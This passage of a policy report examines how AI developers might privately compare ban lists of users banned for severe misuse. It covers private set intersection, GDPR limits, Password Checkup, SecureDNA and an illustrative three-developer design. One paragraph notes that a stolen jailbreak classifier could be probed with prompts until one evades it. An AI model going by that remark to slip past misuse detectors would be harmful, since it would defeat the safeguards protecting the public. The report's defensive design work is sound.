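Applied to PSI, the ruling would separate the methods roughly as follows. These are inferences, since the Court wasn't considering PSI.

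| What A sends about Chen | Can B identify him? | Probably personal data for B? |
|---|---|---|
| A plain hash of his email address | Yes, by hashing likely addresses | Yes |
| A PSI message, with no match | Not without A's secret key | No |
| A PSI message that produces a match | Yes, from B's own records | Yes |
| A noisy fingerprint of his prompt | Perhaps, if B can guess a prompt that names him | Depends on the prompt |

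In every row, the data remains personal for A. Good encryption could relieve B of duties towards people it can't identify, but A would still have to tell its customers that it sends data about them to other developers, and why.

Two other GDPR rules could affect what the companies do with a match. The first is that private companies may generally process records about criminal offences only where the law authorises it. A label such as "planned violence" might fall under this rule, which could make the most useful detail of a match harder to share. The second rule limits decisions that a computer makes alone if they seriously affect someone. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Dana could make a similar argument if B closes accounts automatically because they appear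 on A's list. B would have a stronger defence if a person carefully reviewed the match before closing the account.

The duty to tell people about recipients is hardest to meet for old records. In *EDPS v SRB*, the Court assessed that duty as of the time when the Board collected the data. A developer can add a notice for new customers, but it can't change what it told existing customers when they signed up years ago. A is therefore least likely to have given notice for its accumulated records, which might make a first comparison especially productive.

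## Which arrangement suits which kind of record?

PSI suits lists of bans for serious misuse, because they are short, sensitive and useful mainly where they overlap. For most other records, developers have better options. A record of a new jailbreak, for example, is most useful to a company that has never seen the jailbreak, but PSI would not reveal it to that company.

| Arrangement | Whom developers must trust | What each learns | Do entries outside the overlap help? | Speed | Can a person review the result? |
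|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | One another, to enter honest lists | The shared entries | No | About a second for a million exact entries, far longer for fuzzy matching | Only if the companies exchange evidence afterwards |
| Plain sharing through a trusted body | The body and all its members | Everything the members submit | Yes | Depends on how fast staff check entries | Yes, with any context the sender adds |
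| Private lookup service | Whoever compiles the list and holds the key | Whether an entry it asks about is on the list | Yes, if it asks about open accounts | Seconds per lookup | Only if the list includes something like a case number |
| Secure hardware enclave | The chip maker and the program's authors | Whatever the program releases | Only if the program releases them | Close to ordinary computing | Depends on what the program releases |
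| Shared detectors or written descriptions | The company that made them | How an attack works, but not who used it | Yes | Quick to use, slower to prepare | Yes, on the recipient's own service |

Plain sharing works well for a server that an attacker controls, since few innocent people have a connection to it. It also works for jailbreaks, which the Frontier Model Forum's members already exchange. The main weakness of plain sharing is that one break-in at the central body could expose every member's records. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends protecting any such system as a high-value target.

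An enclave is a sealed area of a processor that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. Each developer would send an encrypted list, and a program inside the enclave would decrypt the lists, compare them and release only the matches. The processor can also sign a statement identifying the program running in the enclave, so the developers can check that nobody has replaced that program.

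Enclaves are most attractive for matching reworded prompts. Comparing a million fingerprints with another million would take about 200 days with the cryptographic method described earlier. At the speed of *BinaryShield*'s unencrypted search, about 250 million comparisons a second, it would take just over an hour. But a flaw in the chip could expose both lists. Thomas, Pullman and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting accounts from credential stuffing with password breach alerting*, ruled out enclaves for a Google service because researchers had already found ways to attack them. Even so, the experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked enclaves and similar hardware fourth among AI security priorities, for protecting models, code and data.

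Detectors and written descriptions let a developer share what it learned from an attack without sharing the record. Developer A could explain a jailbreak technique using its own example instead of the customer's prompt. It could also give developer B a classifier trained on the attack, but this is riskier because anyone who stole the classifier could privately test prompts against it until one went undetected. Neither method would help B find Chen, so they are suitable for sharing techniques but not for identifying accounts.

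If Chen's account with B is still open, comparing ban lists won't find him. B would have to look him up on A's list, and two working services show how it could do that privately.

### How Password Checkup looks up a leaked login

In 2019 Google released Password Checkup, an extension for its Chrome browser that warned people when they used a leaked username and password. Google had collected more than 4 billion leaked logins. It wanted to check users' logins without seeing them, and without giving the collection to anyone who asked. Thomas and colleagues describe the steps:

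1. When Dana logs in to a website, the extension runs her username and password together through a deliberately slow hash function.
2. It scrambles the hash with a one-time secret, as in Diffie-Hellman PSI, and sends the result to Google along with the first 16 bits of the unscrambled hash.
3. Google applies its own secret key to Dana's value and returns it. It also sends every leaked login whose hash starts with the same 16 bits, scrambled with the same key.
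4. The extension removes Dana's secret and checks whether the result is among the leaked logins. Google doesn't learn the answer.

The 16 bits divide the collection into 65,536 groups, so Dana downloads less than 2 megabytes instead of about 110 gigabytes. They also reveal a little about her login. Thomas and colleagues estimated that at least 357,000 logins worldwide would share any given 16 bits, which makes hers hard to single out. But if someone at Google already knew her username, the bits would help them guess her password. *Protocols for checking compromised credentials* (Li, Pal and colleagues, 2019) analysed this weakness. Google planned to compute the bits from the username alone, which would protect the password but double the hashing time.

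In four weeks, 667,716 people installed the extension, and it checked 21 million logins. It gave warnings for 316,531 of them, or 1.5%. Users changed their password after 26% of the warnings and chose to ignore another 26%. A typical check took 8.5 seconds, about half of it for the slow hash, and ran while the user kept browsing. Thomas and colleagues put the cost of serving 500,000 users at $85,500 a year. *Protecting Accounts from Credential Stuffing* (Wright and Mooney, 2020) reports that Google later began building the feature into Chrome.

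The slow hash is meant to discourage guessing. Google let anyone use the service without an account, so it couldn't limit how many guesses each person made and instead made each guess take more computation. That works for logins, because an attacker has to guess the username and password together, but it would protect a ban list much less. At 0.7 seconds per hash, hashing the ten million phone numbers in a US area code would take 81 days on one processor core but only about two hours on a thousand, which an AI company could easily spare. Developers would need a firm limit on lookups, which they could enforce because they know who is asking.

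A developer could attach a case number to a ban using a method that Thomas and colleagues describe for Password Checkup. The method encrypts information attached to an entry so that only someone who already has the matching login can decrypt it. For a ban list, the developer would have to derive the decryption key from the scrambled value rather than from a plain hash of the email address, because a rival could guess the address and compute that hash.

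Companies can also do without a central list. *Detecting Stuffing of a User's Credentials at Her Own Accounts* (2020) proposes that websites privately ask one another about suspicious logins, to catch attackers who try stolen passwords on many sites. AI developers could do the same. B would ask A only about accounts that B's staff already suspected, which would keep B's other customers out of the comparison.

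### How SecureDNA hides both the order and the list

Laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies, and someone could order the genes of a dangerous virus. The companies want to check orders against a list of hazards, but an order may contain trade secrets, and a readable list would help people evade the check. SecureDNA, a free service launched in late 2022, keeps both private. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, explain how:

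1. The DNA company's software cuts an order into short overlapping pieces and scrambles each one with a one-time secret.
2. It sends the scrambled pieces to several key servers, each of which holds part of a key. With five servers, for example, any three can apply the key together, but two can learn nothing about it.
3. The software combines their replies and removes its own secret, which leaves a keyed value for each piece.
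4. It sends these values to a database of hazards scrambled with the same key. The database operator reports any matches but can't read the order or the list.

Baum and colleagues tested the system on 67 million base pairs (the units of DNA) from real orders in the United States, Europe and China. It would have rejected about 0.4% of the sequences, and every gene it rejected was closely related to the hazard it matched. The DNA company also gets a signed, dated receipt showing which version of the list it checked. An AI developer could use such a receipt to show that it had checked an account, without keeping a copy of the other company's list.

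Anyone trying to map the hazard list would have to send guesses through the key servers, which limit how many pieces each DNA company can check in 24 hours. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, found that these limits were weaker than they looked, because DNA companies could create as many access tokens as they liked and set their own limit in each one. The team also demonstrated a working attack in which a corrupt key server posed as an honest company and used up that company's allowance.

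They judged the risk from that attack to be low. SecureDNA's team told them that it relied mainly on monitoring to catch unusual activity and could revoke a company's access. Version 1.1.0 of the software fixed the flaw that made impersonation possible, and the servers now impose their own limits. AI developers likewise should not let the company making the lookups set its own limit.

They would also have to decide how to divide the key. If A, B and C each held a part and all three parts were needed, A couldn't test guesses without the other two seeing how many it made, but any one of them could stop the service by going offline. If two parts were enough, the service would still work with one of them offline, but A and B could work together to uncover C's entries.

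The database operator could also see that A and C had asked about the same person, though not who it was, because the same entry always produces the same keyed value until the key changes. SecureDNA changes its key regularly, which limits how long anyone can make such connections.

SecureDNA also catches altered sequences with exact matching, by adding predicted mutations of each hazard to the list. Developers could have a model write thousands of paraphrases of a jailbreak and list them all. The method would probably work less well for prompts, because a gene stops working if it changes too much, while people can reword a request almost endlessly.

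Entries in both services are also fairly easy to verify, unlike those in ban lists. A password has either leaked or it hasn't, and biologists broadly agree on which viruses are dangerous, whereas a ban is one company's judgement about a person. Mistakes also do less harm in Password Checkup, where someone who gets a false warning only has to choose a new password.

### Who could run a shared system?

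In July 2025 the US AI Action Plan proposed an information sharing and analysis centre, which would be an obvious place to run such a system. A year later Gekker and colleagues still listed the centre as something to build, and there is no public sign that it has opened.

The government has moved faster on software flaws. In July 2026 the White House announced a group through which AI developers and providers of essential services share the software vulnerabilities they find, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The announcement didn't mention misuse records.

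It's also unclear which agency would be in charge. The natural candidate is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. But *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported in October that CISA had no visible role in a White House AI task force. Experts thought its absence could make it harder for the task force to work with infrastructure operators, according to *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026). *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an outside report from August that called for CISA to lead the protection of AI as critical infrastructure, while *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues for a separate AI threat fusion centre.

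*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different kind of central body, a clearinghouse that would collect evidence that a model can do something dangerous, such as help design a pathogen, and pass it to the agencies best placed to respond. Experts need to read and discuss these reports about models, so plain sharing suits them better than PSI. The paper also warns that vague definitions could lead companies to report too much or too little. A shared ban list would have the same problem if each developer decided for itself what counted as severe misuse.

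Gekker and colleagues drew on more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked information sharing second in importance among their priorities for AI security. They suggest, among other projects, privacy-preserving incident sharing, which would use anonymisation, aggregation and access controls. Companies can remove names from a report on how an attack happened, but not when comparing bans, because the name or card number is what they need to match. PSI could find those matches, and the central body could run it without being able to read the lists.

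### An illustration with three developers

The following design is an illustration with invented numbers. Developers A, B and C want to find people whom at least two of them have banned for severe misuse, which they define as planning violence, seeking weapons of mass destruction or breaking into computer systems.

1. When A bans Chen, a second member of its staff confirms that the case meets the definition. A sends an outside auditor a commitment to the entry, which fixes its content without revealing it, and the auditor signs and dates the commitment.
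2. Every Monday, each developer enters its signed bans into a threshold PSI protocol like the one designed for Canadian universities. A coordinator runs the matching server, and each developer holds part of the key.
3. B has banned Chen too. The coordinator tells A and B which of their entries matched, and each finds Chen's payment card in its own records. C hears nothing.
4. Reviewers at A and B reopen their own files. B finds a second account that uses the same card and is still open. They investigate it and close it only if they find misuse there.
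5. If both companies still consider Chen dangerous, they warn C openly, and C decides for itself what to do.

The comparison becomes useful in the last two steps, since A and B had both already banned Chen. Through the match, B finds an account it had missed, and C gets a warning that two companies have checked.

Each list may contain up to 2,000 entries, with at most 100 new ones a week. The auditor supplies dummy entries to bring shorter lists up to 2,000. Computing time isn't a concern, because the Canadian protocol handled 33 much longer lists in about three minutes.

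| Rule | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Only the three developers take part, and they enter only severe bans | Outsiders can't test guesses, and ordinary customers stay off the lists | A match reveals that another developer considered the person dangerous |
| An entry must be on at least two lists | Nobody sees a ban that only one developer has made | A and B can pool their results to work out which matches came from C |
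| The auditor signs each entry at the time of the ban | A developer can't secretly invent or backdate entries for a particular run | The signature proves the date, not the misuse |
| The comparison runs weekly | Rivals can't tell on which day a developer banned someone | They can still tell which week, and matches wait 3.5 days on average |
| Lists have a fixed size and a weekly limit on new entries | Rivals can't learn a list's true length or test thousands of guesses | A developer can still test a few particular people |
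| A person reviews every match | One company's mistake doesn't automatically close an account elsewhere | Reviewers may trust the other company's ban too readily |
| The auditor keeps a record of lists, matches and decisions | Developers can't quietly delete entries or ignore matches | A court could order the auditor to hand over the record |

A daily comparison would cut the average wait to half a day but would reveal more precisely when each company acted. Weekly runs are probably enough for payment cards and verified identities, which tend to last longer than IP addresses. If someone seems about to hurt people, company A should call the police immediately rather than wait for the next run.

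The limit on new entries matters as much as the limit on the list's length. If A could replace its whole list every week, it could test 104,000 guesses a year. If it could add only 100 entries a week, it could test 5,200 a year after the first run and would need a signed commitment for each.

The auditor also checks the evidence behind a random sample of 100 entries from each list. If 50 of A's 2,000 entries were false, the sample would have about an 8% chance of missing them all. If only one were false, the chance would be 95%. A would also have its answer before the audit, because the protocol itself doesn't check signatures.

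Human review helps with that last problem. Suppose A invents an entry for Dana to find out whether B has banned her. If B hasn't, there is no match, and the fake entry probably goes unnoticed. If B has, its reviewer also sees the match and asks A, through the coordinator, what Dana did on A's service, and A has no evidence to provide.
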